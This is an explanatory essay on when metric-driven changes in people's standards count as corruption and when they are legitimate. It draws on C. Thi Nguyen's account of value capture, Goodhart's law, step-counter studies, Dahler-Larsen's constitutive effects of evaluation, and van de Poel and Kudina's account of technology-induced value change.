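# When changes in human standards caused by metrics are corruption and when they are legitimate

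## How a metric can change the standard it was meant to serve

A metric is a standardised, usually numerical, measure that people use to judge or compare performance, such as a school's average test score, a scientist's citation count or a country's gross domestic product. Most metrics are proxies, meaning that people measure or pursue them because they expect them to track a value that is harder to observe. Test scores, for example, are a proxy for education. The value belongs to a person's or group's standard, which is whatever they use to judge whether something is good or has gone well.

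A teacher who started out wanting curious pupils may, after some years of league tables, come to think of a good year as a year of good scores. Scholars disagree about how to judge such changes in standards. Some call them corruption, meaning that the change is objectionable because of how it came about or what was lost. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), describes one form of corruption, in which a simplified outside expression of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning. Others reply that human standards have always developed together with instruments such as writing, clocks and money, so there is no original standard, free of their influence, to corrupt. In a similar spirit, the political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen uses the term "constitutive effects" for the ways in which a measure helps to define what people take it to describe. Hardly anyone thinks that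 all changes in standards caused by metrics are bad or that all are good, and most of the difficulty lies in finding a test that separates the legitimate ones from the objectionable ones.

### What can happen to someone who counts steps

Suppose a woman wants to be healthier and buys a step counter. Her standard is health as she understands it, which might include sleeping well, keeping up with her children and living a long time. Her metric is her daily step count, which she uses as a proxy for health.

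Step count is a reasonable proxy for health. *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (Ding et al., 2025) pooled studies that recorded people's steps with devices and then followed their health. People who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47% lower risk of death than people who took 2,000. The studies were observational, and the review warns of residual confounding. For example, sick people walk less, so walking itself may account for only part of the gap.

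Four things can now follow, and only two of them involve a change in her standard.

Someone who tracks her steps may make informed use of the number. *Can a Free Wearable Activity Tracker Change Behavior?* reports that eight of ten tracker users in a physician-led wellness group were surprised by what the device showed about their normal activity. Some had known that they sat a lot and were still disappointed, while two were walking more than they had thought. They learned something about their lives and could act on it. Informed use also includes checking whether the number serves the goal. Nguyen describes a person who chases steps for a few months, then asks whether her body works better and whether she is happier, and keeps, adjusts or drops the target accordingly. In the University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10000 a day step goal, study suggests* (2025), researchers who reviewed step studies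 described the extra benefit beyond 7,000 steps as modest for most outcomes. Someone who lowers her goal from 10,000 after reading this has changed her target but not her standard.

She may also game the metric, which means raising it without serving its purpose, while her own standard stays the same. CBS News' *Fitbit users find creative hacks to cheat the system* describes a man whose insurance payments depended on his step count. He put his tracker in a sock and ran it in an unheated dryer for an hour and a half, which earned him 11,000 steps. Fortune (2016) relayed reports of people who strapped trackers to hamster wheels, ceiling fans and dogs to win office contests. Gaming makes the number uninformative and may defraud an insurer. But the man with the dryer presumably did not think he had exercised, so his idea of health had not changed. Gaming is therefore a side issue here.

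A deeper change occurs when the metric replaces the standard. Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends, both Fitbit wearers. The friends would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The story is second-hand, but interviews with app users contain something similar on a smaller scale. Tobin, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Using photovoice to explore young women's experiences of behaviour change techniques*, gave 32 inactive Australian women aged 18 to 24 one of two fitness apps for two weeks, then interviewed them about photographs they had taken during that time. Many could not log some of their exercise and felt that it "did not count". One had forgotten to start the app at the beginning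 of a walk and wondered whether to bother with the full distance, since the record would not show it, though the walk would have done her body the same good either way. Two weeks is too short to establish a new standard, and some of this may be ordinary annoyance at a faulty record. Still, if the attitude lasted and spread to the rest of her exercise, the app's count would have replaced physical benefit as her standard for exercise.

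The remaining possibility is discovery: the metric draws a person's attention to something her old standard wrongly left out. Another woman in the same study logged her daily dog walks. She had been dividing her days into doing nothing and exercising, and the log made her see that she was already active every day, which in turn made moderate exercise feel within reach. Sharon and Zandbergen, in ethnographic work on the Quantified Self, a movement of people who record data about themselves, found members who tracked themselves as a practice of mindfulness, and others who did it to resist social norms. For such people numbers can loosen a received standard. (A third woman in the Melbourne study said that she did not care about the numbers at all, so nothing on this list is inevitable.)

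Replacement and discovery are hard to tell apart from outside. In both, a person comes to judge her days differently because of a measure, and she may be pleased about it. Calling the change a discovery implies that the new standard is better than the old one. That seems easy to judge in the dog walker's case, because she mostly learned a fact, that she moved more than she had supposed, and it matters to her because she already cared about her health. Changes that don't rest on a new fact can be harder to judge.

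### Why Goodhart's law does not settle the matter

Most discussions of metrics going wrong start from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim about monetary policy in 1975. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, find the same pattern in fields as different as neuroscience and ecology. They argue that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that makes it a worse approximation of the goal, though it often still tracks the goal in part.

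Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this can happen, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In the model, a "true utility function" scores how good each state of the world is, based on many features. The proxy depends on only some of those features, as a step count covers only part of health. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. Anyone who maximises the proxy will therefore keep taking resources from the features it omits until those features reach their lowest possible level.

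Neth's example has two features, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is their sum, neither can fall below zero, and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. If people start at 3 and 3 and pursue only happiness, happiness rises to about 4.25, beauty drops to 0, and the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If they start at 2 and 2, the same pursuit raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Maximising a proxy therefore does not always leave people worse off than they were. According to Neth, it eventually does if some feature the proxy omits is now above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Friendship seems to meet this condition in many people's lives, because no attainable gain would make up for losing all their friends.

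These useful results all depend on comparing the proxy with a goal that doesn't change. The formal literature makes this explicit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes $G$ for the goal, $M$ for the metric and $\xi$ for the discrepancy between them, and uses $G$ as the standard of success throughout. In the strong case, pushing $M$ ever higher drives the expected value of $G$ towards its minimum. When there is no Goodhart effect, $G$ goes to its maximum.

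The goal $G$ can also change. If the woman with the step counter comes to care only about steps, her proxy and her goal become the same thing. The discrepancy between them is then zero, so there is no failure under Goodhart's law. Judged by that discrepancy, the complete replacement of her original goal is a perfect success. Neth offers proxy failure as an explanation of why value capture is often bad. This explanation works for anyone who still judges by the original utility function, but the two camps disagree about whether one should.

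The essay *Goodhart* observes that the stock examples mostly involve people who are wrong about what pursuing the proxy will produce. An administrator who expects higher test scores to mean better-educated children, but gets children drilled for the test, has made a mistake by his own standards. The converted step counter also differs from these cases because she may have made no mistake, since she knows that she sees her friends less and no longer minds much.

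### The problem of which standard judges

In an invented example, a man has Saturday morning free and can either go paddling with friends or run on a treadmill. He scores each option from 0 to 10 for steps, company and enjoyment, and his standard is the weight he gives each of the three. Before he bought a tracker, he gave steps a weight of 0.2, company 0.4 and enjoyment 0.4. After a year with it, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05.

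| Invented example | Steps | Company | Enjoyment | Total by old weights | Total by new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paddling with friends | 2 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 | 2.65 |
| Treadmill | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3.6 | 9.2 |

Each total is the sum of the scores multiplied by their weights. With the old weights, for example, paddling gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.2. The scores stay the same when the weights change, since he has learned nothing new about how fun the treadmill is or how much he enjoys his friends' company.

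Switching to the treadmill loses him 3.6 points by his old weights, half the value of his morning, but gains him 6.55 by his new ones. He now thinks he was right to switch, and his former self would have said with equal confidence that he was wrong. The problem is deciding which set of weights to use when judging the switch.

Although 6.55 is more than 3.6, the sizes don't settle the question, because the two figures come from different weightings. Adding them together amounts to judging by the average of the two sets of weights (0.55, 0.225 and 0.225), a third standard that neither the earlier man nor the later one holds. The treadmill scores higher under that standard, 6.4 to 4.925, largely because his new weights are so lopsided. With this method, the more extreme a conversion is, the more easily the new standard overrides the old one. Any formal rule for choosing the judging standard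 needs a justification from outside the arithmetic.

A standard also gains no support from the high score it gives to the option it was used to choose. Whatever their weights are, people who pick the option that scores highest by those weights will find, when they check with the same weights, that they picked well. So a convert's satisfaction with his new life is weak evidence that the change was good, and the horror his former self would have felt is equally weak evidence that it was bad. Unlike the people in the example, real people can also draw on their opinions about their own weights. A man can care a great deal about steps while wishing that he cared less.

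The example also suggests why such changes can go unnoticed. If the weight on steps rises gradually from 0.2, while the weights on company and enjoyment stay equal to each other, paddling stays ahead until the weight on steps reaches about 0.45. Until then, his standard is changing but he still spends his Saturdays paddling. After a small further increase, he goes to the gym instead.

Education is supposed to change people's standards, so not every change of standard is corruption. Nguyen, who sympathizes with the critics of metrics, describes a friend who taught him to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, after which he developed a taste of his own. Before that, he was in no position to judge the taste he ended up with. Treating every change as corruption means, in practice, always judging by the earlier standard. We would then have to count Nguyen's new taste as damage, along with that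 of every student who once found poetry boring and now reads it for pleasure. We would also be protecting whichever standard happened to come first, even if it came from an advertiser or an older metric.

The opposite answer is to always judge by the new weights, so that any change is fine if the person is content with it afterwards. This would make indoctrination acceptable, because a cult's devoted members are glad of their devotion, and more thorough indoctrination leaves fewer of them with regrets. An employer could similarly use a scoreboard to train staff to despise any work that earned no points, then cite their enthusiasm as proof that the scheme had done them good.

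Judging the change by the earlier standard or the later one, simply because of when it was held, is arbitrary, since either standard could be good or bad. Four less arbitrary tests are whether the person changed autonomously, whether she would endorse the change on reflection, whether the process that produced it was acceptable, and whether enough variety of standards remains afterward.

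## The case that metrics corrupt values

Nguyen has made the best-known philosophical argument that metrics corrupt people's standards. He discussed value capture in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), defended the idea at length in his 2024 paper, and made it central to *The Score* (January 2026), a book for general readers.

Nguyen's definition of value capture changed between 2020 and 2024. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White 2024) quotes the 2020 version, a sequence of four steps that ends with people's lives getting worse. Nguyen dropped that last step in 2024. Value capture is therefore no longer harmful by definition, and anyone who thinks it harms people has to argue for that separately.

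### What counts as value capture

Nguyen now sets three conditions for value capture. First, an agent (a person or a group) has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, the agent spends time in a setting, often an institution, that expresses some value explicitly, usually in simplified form. Third, that expression comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant part of life, and the agent uses it exactly as given.

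Leslie (2023), in *Seduced By The Machine*, finds Nguyen slightly vague about "values" and takes the word to mean the things people care about most and aim for. Nguyen's examples also include people's standards, the criteria they use to decide whether they have done well.

The Fitbit wearers who skipped the opera on their European holiday meet all three conditions, if Nguyen has understood them correctly. They presumably travelled for a mixture of reasons, including art, food, old friends and exercise. Their trackers measured only the exercise, and they had no "Artbit or Friendbit", as he puts it, to give them a competing number. The definition requires only that a metric dominate its own part of life, which for a step count would be fitness, but here the step count dominated the whole holiday.

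Capture can happen before or after an agent's values are settled. In what Nguyen calls replacement cases, a metric displaces the agent's settled values. In shortcut cases, the agent is still working out what to care about and takes a ready-made value instead. For example, an applicant who has never asked what she wants from a legal education might simply aim for the highest-ranked law school. She had no earlier standard for the ranking to displace, so if something has gone wrong for her, it must be that a better standard never formed. A critic then needs to explain what would have made that standard better.

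Some captures are harder to see than others. Someone who chose a career for joy and now cares only about the money has undergone wholesale capture, and would now describe her values differently. In application capture, a person professes the same values but applies a different standard. Nguyen imagines an academic who would say at any point in his career that he cares about truth, wisdom and understanding. Over the years, though, he has come to judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal that published it, and he writes more of whatever scores well. A survey that asked people what they valued would miss such cases, which Nguyen suspects are just as common as wholesale capture.

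He seems to have been one of them himself. In an interview that Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes, he recalls entering philosophy because he loved questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he encountered rankings of journals and departments, grew obsessed with moving up them, and wrote technical work that bored him. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a design podcast's account of the book, nobody told him to care about the rankings, but other philosophers talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing them.

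Metrics can also corrupt the values of groups. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied the Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life. The committee that produced the ranking published it with a long report explaining how badly a single number oversimplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their rank, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. National prestige is also a reward, so ordinary incentives may explain some of this behavior.

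Much everyday use of metrics falls outside the definition. Someone who reviews her step target and is ready to drop it is using a controlled proxy, because she can still overrule the number based on her fuller idea of health. A student who wants to reform immigration law may look up a school's rank because a prestigious degree will bring influence, then choose a lower-ranked school that teaches activism better. She is using the ranking as information. Nguyen also doesn't object to values that people borrow and then adapt, such as his own love of jazz, which he learned from a friend. He calls it naive to think that values must come from within, with no social origin.

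People can gradually cross these lines. Nguyen has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten that larger goal.

### The argument from tailoring

Nguyen argues that captured values tend to fit people badly. He allows that values come from outside and that people often consent to capture, so he cannot object to capture on the grounds of outside origin or lack of consent.

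He starts from an account of how people acquire specific goals, which he takes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997). According to Millgram, people try out goals by living with them for a while, and they learn from experience how well the goals suit them. A runner who wants a faster marathon time, for example, did not deduce that goal from a general theory of the good life. The signs of how well a goal fits include interest and enjoyment or boredom and listlessness. People who heed these signs and adjust their goals end up with values that suit their temperament and circumstances.

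Nguyen's own example is rock climbing. Climbers share a scale of difficulty, and most beginners try to work their way up it. When Nguyen did this, his climbing days filled with exhaustion and dread. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home restored. Groups can adjust their values in a similar way. Improvising comedians have learned through many performances to accept every suggestion a partner makes and build on it. The rule works well on stage but would be a disaster in analytic philosophy, where people make progress by attacking each other's arguments.

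Nguyen next considers what institutions need from a metric, drawing on historians and social scientists, especially Theodore Porter, whose *Trust in Numbers* (1995) contrasts two English measures of land. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country. Hides gave people the information they most wanted about a piece of land, but only locals who knew the soil, the weather and the game could say how big a hide was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record acres, add them up and compare them across a kingdom without knowing anything about farming. But because an acre doesn't reflect how productive the land is, a grant of ten acres may or may not feed a family.

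School grades also give up detail to make comparison easier. A teacher's written comments can address one thing for a future nurse and another for a future lawyer, but an admissions officer cannot sort a spreadsheet by them. Grade averages are easy to sort because they leave such differences out. Large institutions need numbers that stay stable, make sense to people who share little background, and mean the same thing in every office. Even a large, well-run charity with no wish to control anyone needs them. Nguyen therefore doubts that better metrics would solve the problem, since the rigidity that makes a metric useful to an institution also makes it a poor personal value.

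His conclusion follows from the two steps together. People do better with values they have adjusted in light of experience, and institutional metrics have to be hard to adjust. Someone who adopts such a metric unchanged gives up that adjustment, so her values will probably fit her less well than they could have.

Informed consent does not remove this problem, because a person can freely adopt values that fit them badly. Nguyen compares consensual capture to clicking "accept" on a software licence, where a user takes the whole package or none of it. A Fitbit wearer likewise has no say in how the device counts steps. Nguyen argues that people who shape their own values get better ones, because they know more about their own lives than any institution does. He likens this to the defence of democracy on the ground that citizens know things their rulers don't. He remains undecided about whether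 choosing one's own values is also good in itself.

The argument also suggests a way to judge a change of standard without assuming that either the old standard or the new one is right. The man who came to prefer the treadmill to paddling with friends could ask whether his Saturdays now leave him refreshed or flat. His satisfaction would be weak evidence for the new standard, because he has already adopted it. His feelings are most informative when they conflict with that standard, as Nguyen's did when he judged his climbing by the difficulty scale and was miserable.

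### Why people adopt metrics anyway

Nguyen offers cognitive fluency, the feeling of ease with which people take in information, as one explanation for why borrowed metrics are popular even if they fit badly. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to accept a claim when it is familiar or printed in a legible typeface, although neither makes it truer. Numbers are very familiar, so a league table may seem more trustworthy than a person's vague sense that some school would suit them better. Nguyen extrapolates from these findings, which are about belief in claims, to the adoption of values.

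Metrics also make it easier to explain oneself. Nguyen took up yo-yoing while researching scoring systems, and 99% Invisible reports the looks he gets when he mentions it at dinner parties. He can't easily explain there why it moves him, but everyone would quickly understand if he were trying to beat a record. When a whole profession adopts the same number, its members no longer have to make sense of one another's unusual passions. Being able to explain something is usually a sign of understanding it, so people who can justify themselves this easily may trust their metric more than they should.

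Clear goals are also pleasant in themselves. In ordinary life, people struggle to say what they want, to settle conflicts between their aims, and to tell whether they have succeeded. A game relieves them of these struggles for an hour or two because its rules define exactly what counts as winning. Nguyen thinks that people who adopt a metric get some of that relief in the rest of their lives, but in exchange they pursue a simpler goal.

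These benefits are real and reasonable to want, but they are hard to separate from the costs. If an academic adjusted her measure of success to suit herself, it would no longer give her a ready-made justification, because her colleagues would not know what her score meant.

### Value collapse

If Millgram is right, people living under a goal that fits them badly should get bored and change it. Nguyen's theory of value collapse is meant to explain why they often don't. According to the abstract of a talk he gave (University of Oslo, *C. Thi Nguyen*, 2022), values govern what people look at and how carefully. A highly explicit value sharply limits what seems worth investigating, and it makes people feel there is nothing more to learn about what matters.

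The error can then be hard to notice, because the experiences that might lead someone to revise her value mostly lie outside what the metric measures, and she has little reason to seek them out. If the Fitbit wearers skip every opera because it involves too few steps, they will miss an experience that might have shown them what the step count leaves out. Nguyen recommends playful and aesthetic attitudes, which leave open the question of what matters.

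White accepts the theory but complains that Nguyen gives too little evidence that values limit attention in this way, so he turns to experiments on attention. In a 2011 study by Brian Anderson and colleagues, participants learned, without realising it, to associate a colour with winning money. Later they had to find targets that had nothing to do with colour. They took longer to find them when the once-rewarded colour appeared, and the delay was greater when that colour was closer to the target.

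The experiment shows that past rewards can pull attention away from a present task. White admits that reward and value differ, and that laboratory conditions are very different from life online, where he wants to apply the theory. The experiment also did not compare explicit values with vague ones, so it cannot test Nguyen's distinctive claim that explicit values narrow attention more. White concludes only that people can still look beyond a captured value but have less and less motivation to do so.

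Nguyen's career fits this weaker version. He was guided by the rankings for years, but he didn't have to look for evidence against them because his own boredom supplied it. 99% Invisible reports that he had spent ten years in philosophy and nearly quit before he abandoned the metrics and followed his curiosity. A missed pleasure is much easier to overlook than misery of that kind, so value collapse seems most likely among people who are fairly content under their metric and would have been happier with something they never tried.

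### Whether the fault lies in metrics or in rigid adoption

Nguyen does not condemn measurement as such, and he says he is not trying to show that value capture is always wrong. Value capture trades fine tuning for efficiency, and he thinks people see the efficiency more readily than the loss. When a society wants to cut carbon emissions or vaccinate a population, a precise, shared target may well be worth the loss of nuance. He finds it much harder to see what people gain by sharing one specification of fitness or musical taste, so he recommends keeping different values for different scales of life.

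*Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, an anonymous reply to a draft of Nguyen's paper, objects that a Fitbit owner already did her reflecting when she decided to buy the device, much as someone might decide once to wear the same suit every day. The essay adds that she should check from time to time whether her reasons still hold. That condition leaves little to dispute, because a person who reviews a metric and can drop it is using a controlled proxy by Nguyen's definition. The reply is weak without it, since on the day she buys the tracker she lacks the experience of living by it that she would need to judge whether it suits her.

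People who flourish under a standard target are a harder case. Suppose three people would do best with 4,000, 7,000 and 13,000 steps a day, and an institution gives them all the average, 8,000. The target is far too high for one of them and far too low for another, but the person in the middle will do well. Nguyen accepts that some people are lucky in this way, and says some climbers thrive on the difficulty scale that made him miserable.

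Nguyen includes such people in his account when he explains why he avoids the word "alienation". On many accounts, alienated people are divided against themselves, unable to identify with their work, and often depressed. But a captured person can be wholehearted and energetic, like a capitalist devoted entirely to money. Nguyen describes such people as simplified in ways that suit an institution. He also wants to distance his account from Marxist accounts of alienation, since a fully socialist bureaucracy could capture people's values too.

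This is a fair description of many ambitious people, but it weakens the tailoring argument in their case. The happy capitalist is getting excellent feedback by the test that Nguyen takes from Millgram. Nguyen could answer that the capitalist would be happier with values she had made herself, or that value collapse has hidden the alternatives from her. Either answer needs evidence about lives she has not tried. Without it, the argument supports a warning about what usually happens when people adopt metrics without adapting them, but it doesn't establish whether doing so was bad for someone who has thrived.

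People who are happy with the values they took from a metric may also make others worse off. Nguyen's relative lost her dinners with friends and her company at the opera, no matter how much those friends enjoyed their step counts. The anonymous essay calls this an externality, a harm to someone who had no part in the choice. The tailoring argument mainly concerns how well a value serves the person who holds it, so a complaint on the relative's behalf needs a separate basis.

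Michael Ridge raises a deeper objection, about cases where fine tuning is itself the danger. Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, argues that people with destructive addictions can benefit from capture because it displaces their richer and subtler values. Suppose a drinker weighs each glass on its merits. One more on a pleasant evening with friends may do no detectable harm, so she has a reasonable case for it every time, yet after some years the drinking ruins her health. She would do better to follow a blunt rule, or keep an unbroken count of sober days, and refuse to reopen the question. Ridge extends the point to any series of choices in which deciding well each time leaves a person worse off than sticking blindly to a good policy.

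He was answering the 2020 version of Nguyen's account, in which capture made lives worse by definition. His cases fit the 2024 version as worthwhile trade-offs. They still expose the tailoring argument's assumption that a person's feelings are a reliable guide to how well her values fit, since a drink feels good to an alcoholic. Blunt rules also carry risks. Tampere University's *Value capture in gamification can help deal with addiction* notes Ridge's warning that preaching absolutism can become a self-fulfilling prophecy and lead people to abandon the attempt.

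A metric that people could adjust would seem to give them clarity without the poor fit. Nguyen has tried something like it with grades, the one large metric he controls. In his class on the ethics of technology and design, the students now decide democratically how he will grade them and what work they will do. 99% Invisible reports that he was delighted with the system they built but cared more about the arguments they had over what an education is for. This is one teacher's report on his own class, and the students adjusted only the criteria. If their grades go into an average alongside everyone else's, an employer will read them like any others.

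*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* (2025), a paper in *Philosophy of Science*, argues against philosophers who want scientists to fit their measures to the values of the people concerned. It takes earthquake scales as an example of successful measurement. To design and test those scales, seismologists had to set such values aside in favour of theoretical concerns. The paper concludes that fitting measures to people's values will often conflict with measuring well. Earthquake scales are a single case, and few people guide their lives by them. But if the conclusion holds more widely, it supports Nguyen's claim that good metrics are hard to tailor, and it counts against the hope of curing value capture with more personal metrics. A runner can weight distance, pace and pleasure to suit herself and add them up, but other people will learn little from the total.

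### *The Score* and its critics

In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems that make work and school joyless are so enjoyable in games. His answer, as 99% Invisible summarises it, is that players stay in charge. A game's definition of success is temporary, and anyone who dislikes it can stop playing. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people want to win, from striving play, in which they take on the desire to win for a while because they enjoy the struggle.

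His favourite illustration is fly-fishing. In passages that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes from the book, he says that trying to catch fish gives him something to look for in a river. Because he is looking, he notices how the insects change through the day, and that the first mayflies hatch at about the time the hummingbirds appear. He writes that catching fish is the goal of fly-fishing, "but not the purpose".

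The example fits poorly with the simplest version of value collapse, in which explicit goals always narrow what people notice. Catching a fish is a very explicit goal, yet it widened his attention. When he is alone at a river without that goal, he says, he gets bored within a minute. The harm seems to depend on treating the goal as the final measure of what matters, and an angler who can go home happy without a fish doesn't treat it that way.

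The book also extends the criticism beyond recent technology. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen*, Nguyen says he set out to explain the effects of algorithms and gamification over the past 20 years. His reading persuaded him that these were only the latest stage in a 400-year spread of data collection into every part of life, and bureaucratisation became his central concept.

He offers few ways to escape. People can quit a game freely, whereas an employee who ignores her performance targets may lose her job. He suggests keeping some ironic distance, so that a writer who needs subscribers to reach people remains willing to lose some of them to say what she wants. Even he finds this difficult. He catches himself wanting to cut his son's screen time, although he knows that the measure counts an hour of inane videos the same as an hour spent building elaborate architecture in Minecraft. His own screen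 time once rose sharply because he was reading two translations of Kant.

Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, criticizes this gap. He notes that the subtitle promises to tell readers how to stop playing somebody else's game, yet Nguyen admits near the end, "I don't have a great answer here." Martin, who writes about board games, also complains that Nguyen often conflates games with other things to connect his two subjects. The first complaint is fair to make about the subtitle, but Nguyen can be right about the problem without having a solution. The second matters more to the argument, because Nguyen's evidence that people can take up rigid goals without harm comes largely from activities they are free to leave.

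The long history of bureaucracy creates a difficulty for Nguyen's case, which depends on a contrast between rich values and the thin versions that institutions hand out. If bureaucracies have been shaping people's motives for 400 years, many of the values that now seem rich and personal, such as an academic's love of rigour or a runner's pride in a marathon time, developed alongside examinations, stopwatches and official records.

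## The case that standards always develop with their instruments

Some scholars in evaluation research, the philosophy of technology and the history of science consider it normal for standards to develop alongside instruments, and they see a metric as one more instrument. Few of them set out to defend league tables, but they doubt that metrics spoil something that was complete before anyone measured it.

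### How evaluation helps to make what it measures

People have to sort things into categories before they can count them. Dahler-Larsen (2015) argues in *The Evaluation Society* that these categories give people a language for describing a practice, and that people can make the description more accurate by acting on it. Evaluation therefore helps to create what it is meant to measure, through what he calls constitutive effects.

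The most familiar change that metrics cause is to the content of work. Where pupils sit important tests, teachers choose topics, materials and even the curriculum to suit the test. Metrics also change how people judge performance. The quality of a hospital or a museum is hard to measure but time is easy to measure, so evaluators usually come to ask how quickly and how often things are done. Evaluation also changes people's roles. A student who fills in a satisfaction survey acts as a customer, and the survey measures her teachers' popularity, which changes how they deal with each other and with their managers.

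Together these effects can produce a world view, which is Dahler-Larsen's fourth domain. Scoring researchers by their publications assumes that research is a kind of production. PISA, the international comparison of pupils' test results, assumes that education is a competition between countries, one that makes sense only if all countries want the same things from their schools.

His last domain is how people know things, and his example is a Danish system that gives researchers points for publications, with extra points for the most reputable fifth, and allocates research money to institutions by their totals. Its supporters considered counting more objective than peer review, in which other experts judge a piece of work, but only peer-reviewed work earns points. Dahler-Larsen reports that editors therefore invite him to contribute chapters, promising that each will go through peer review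 and earn points, and assuring him that the reviewers won't reject it. A favourable review used to be evidence that a chapter was good, but it is very little evidence when acceptance is promised in advance, and the points system still depends on it.

Dahler-Larsen asked one of the system's designers what would stop him from collecting points through many low-ranking publications. The designer replied that Dahler-Larsen would care too much about what his colleagues thought of him. Dahler-Larsen concluded that the indicator works only because researchers hold values it does not contain, and that nobody can assume those values will survive its use.

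This comes close to Nguyen's worry. Dahler-Larsen uses "constitutive" to describe what evaluation does, not to praise it. He is wary of powerful organisations using standardised evaluation and wants people to remain able to contest it. His examples illustrate how such effects work, but they cannot show how common or large the effects are.

### Two replies to critics of evaluation

Dahler-Larsen argues that no natural form of teaching existed before people began to form ideas about it. Every period has made its own version out of beliefs about children, authority and the kind of society that schools should prepare pupils for. He is replying to critics who say that evaluation is opposed to authentic life, and that tests and surveys intrude on a natural relationship between teachers and pupils. A critic who wants to return to teaching as it was before evaluation has to say how far back to go.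 Dahler-Larsen asks whether we should also give up diaries, which are tools for systematic reflection, and mirrors, which let people see themselves from outside, and whether we should abandon thermometers and ask ourselves if we feel warm. The same question could apply to writing and clocks.

The reply works against anyone who thinks an earlier standard was good because it was original, since there was no original standard. But Nguyen's argument does not depend on one, because he accepts that values come from other people and from institutions. He objects that metrics are hard to adjust, and a value with a long social history may still be much easier to adjust than a grade average. Standards can also get worse without ever having had an original state, just as a motorway through the market square can make a town worse even if its residents have already rebuilt it many times.

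Dahler-Larsen concedes that love, care and self-respect can lose their meaning when people evaluate them, and asks how a parent would rate their love for each of their children on a scale of one to ten. He suggests that people may protect such things because they care about them and think it wise, without claiming that the things are authentic. This is a better reason than authenticity, but it doesn't explain how to tell when protection is wise.

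Other critics focus on unintended consequences. When officials measured how long emergency patients waited to meet a nurse, some hospitals hired nurses to say hello to each patient on arrival. Dahler-Larsen objects that calling such a result "unintended" presupposes an original intention to compare it with. Official declarations are poor evidence of what anyone intended. Different people want different things from the same indicator, and they may find new purposes for it later. A network of evaluations has no single designer. Some supposed side effects, such as making teaching more marketable, may be what some politicians wanted.

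He is right that whether a consequence was intended does not determine whether it is good. Measurement can usefully draw attention to something neglected, and he mentions the psychosocial environment at work, which research helped put on the political agenda. But the hospital greeting can still be criticized, because patients come to an emergency room for treatment and a greeting does not provide it. A critic can appeal to the purposes of the people affected without knowing what the target's designer intended.

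### How people revise values when technology unsettles them

Dahler-Larsen describes how measures reshape practices but says less about how people arrive at new values. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) addresses this question by building on the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey. It defines values as tools for evaluating situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and share, to some extent, with others in their society. Privacy, for instance, helps people judge a new situation and notice what is at stake in it, though it may not suit every new situation.

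On this account, a change in values starts with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. They respond with what he called inquiry, trying out their existing values as hypotheses, reinterpreting them if necessary, and acting on the result to see whether it settles the trouble. New technology creates situations that existing values don't fit well, but it changes values only indirectly, since people still have to feel the unease and work out a response.

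Van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three outcomes, including value dynamism and value adaptation, with an example about bread. Jane is very hungry and wants all four slices that she has to share with her brother Bob. She also believes in justice, and she decides that here it means dividing the bread according to hunger, so she takes three slices and leaves him one. This is value dynamism, in which people reinterpret an existing value for a particular situation. If Jane and many others reach similar conclusions about other goods, their society may come to understand justice as distribution according to need. That would be value adaptation, a lasting change in a shared value.

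Value emergence happens when people come to hold a value they did not have before. For example, in a society with no idea of justice, whoever had food might keep it all, and the others would get angry. Since most people would sometimes be without food, they might discover that sharing works better and then extend the idea to other goods.

Google Glass, camera-equipped smart glasses introduced in 2013, is the main technological example of value dynamism. Google presented privacy as the wearer's control over her own information. This did not help people nearby, who could not tell whether she was filming them in a restaurant or a locker room. They began to describe privacy in other ways, such as the freedom to be in public without strangers' attention. If those ideas spread to the wider debate about digital technology, the change would count as value adaptation.

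Van de Poel and Kudina use the right to be forgotten as their example of adaptation. The early internet encouraged people to keep everything. Then people began to lose jobs over old photographs and convictions, and in 2014 Europeans gained a right to have some material about themselves removed. Their example of value emergence is sustainability, which became a global concern after the United Nations' Brundtland report of 1987.

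Van de Poel and Kudina recognise that the boundaries between the three types are loose. A British law of 1974 already allowed people to leave some convictions behind, so the right to be forgotten may be only a new balance between old values. The term "sustainability" dates from 1713, when it concerned German forests. This vagueness does little to weaken the broader claim that people's values change as they deal with new problems. Jane's lunch raises a more serious difficulty, because her new interpretation of justice happens to suit her. Van de Poel and Kudina remark that she would do better to involve Bob in the inquiry.

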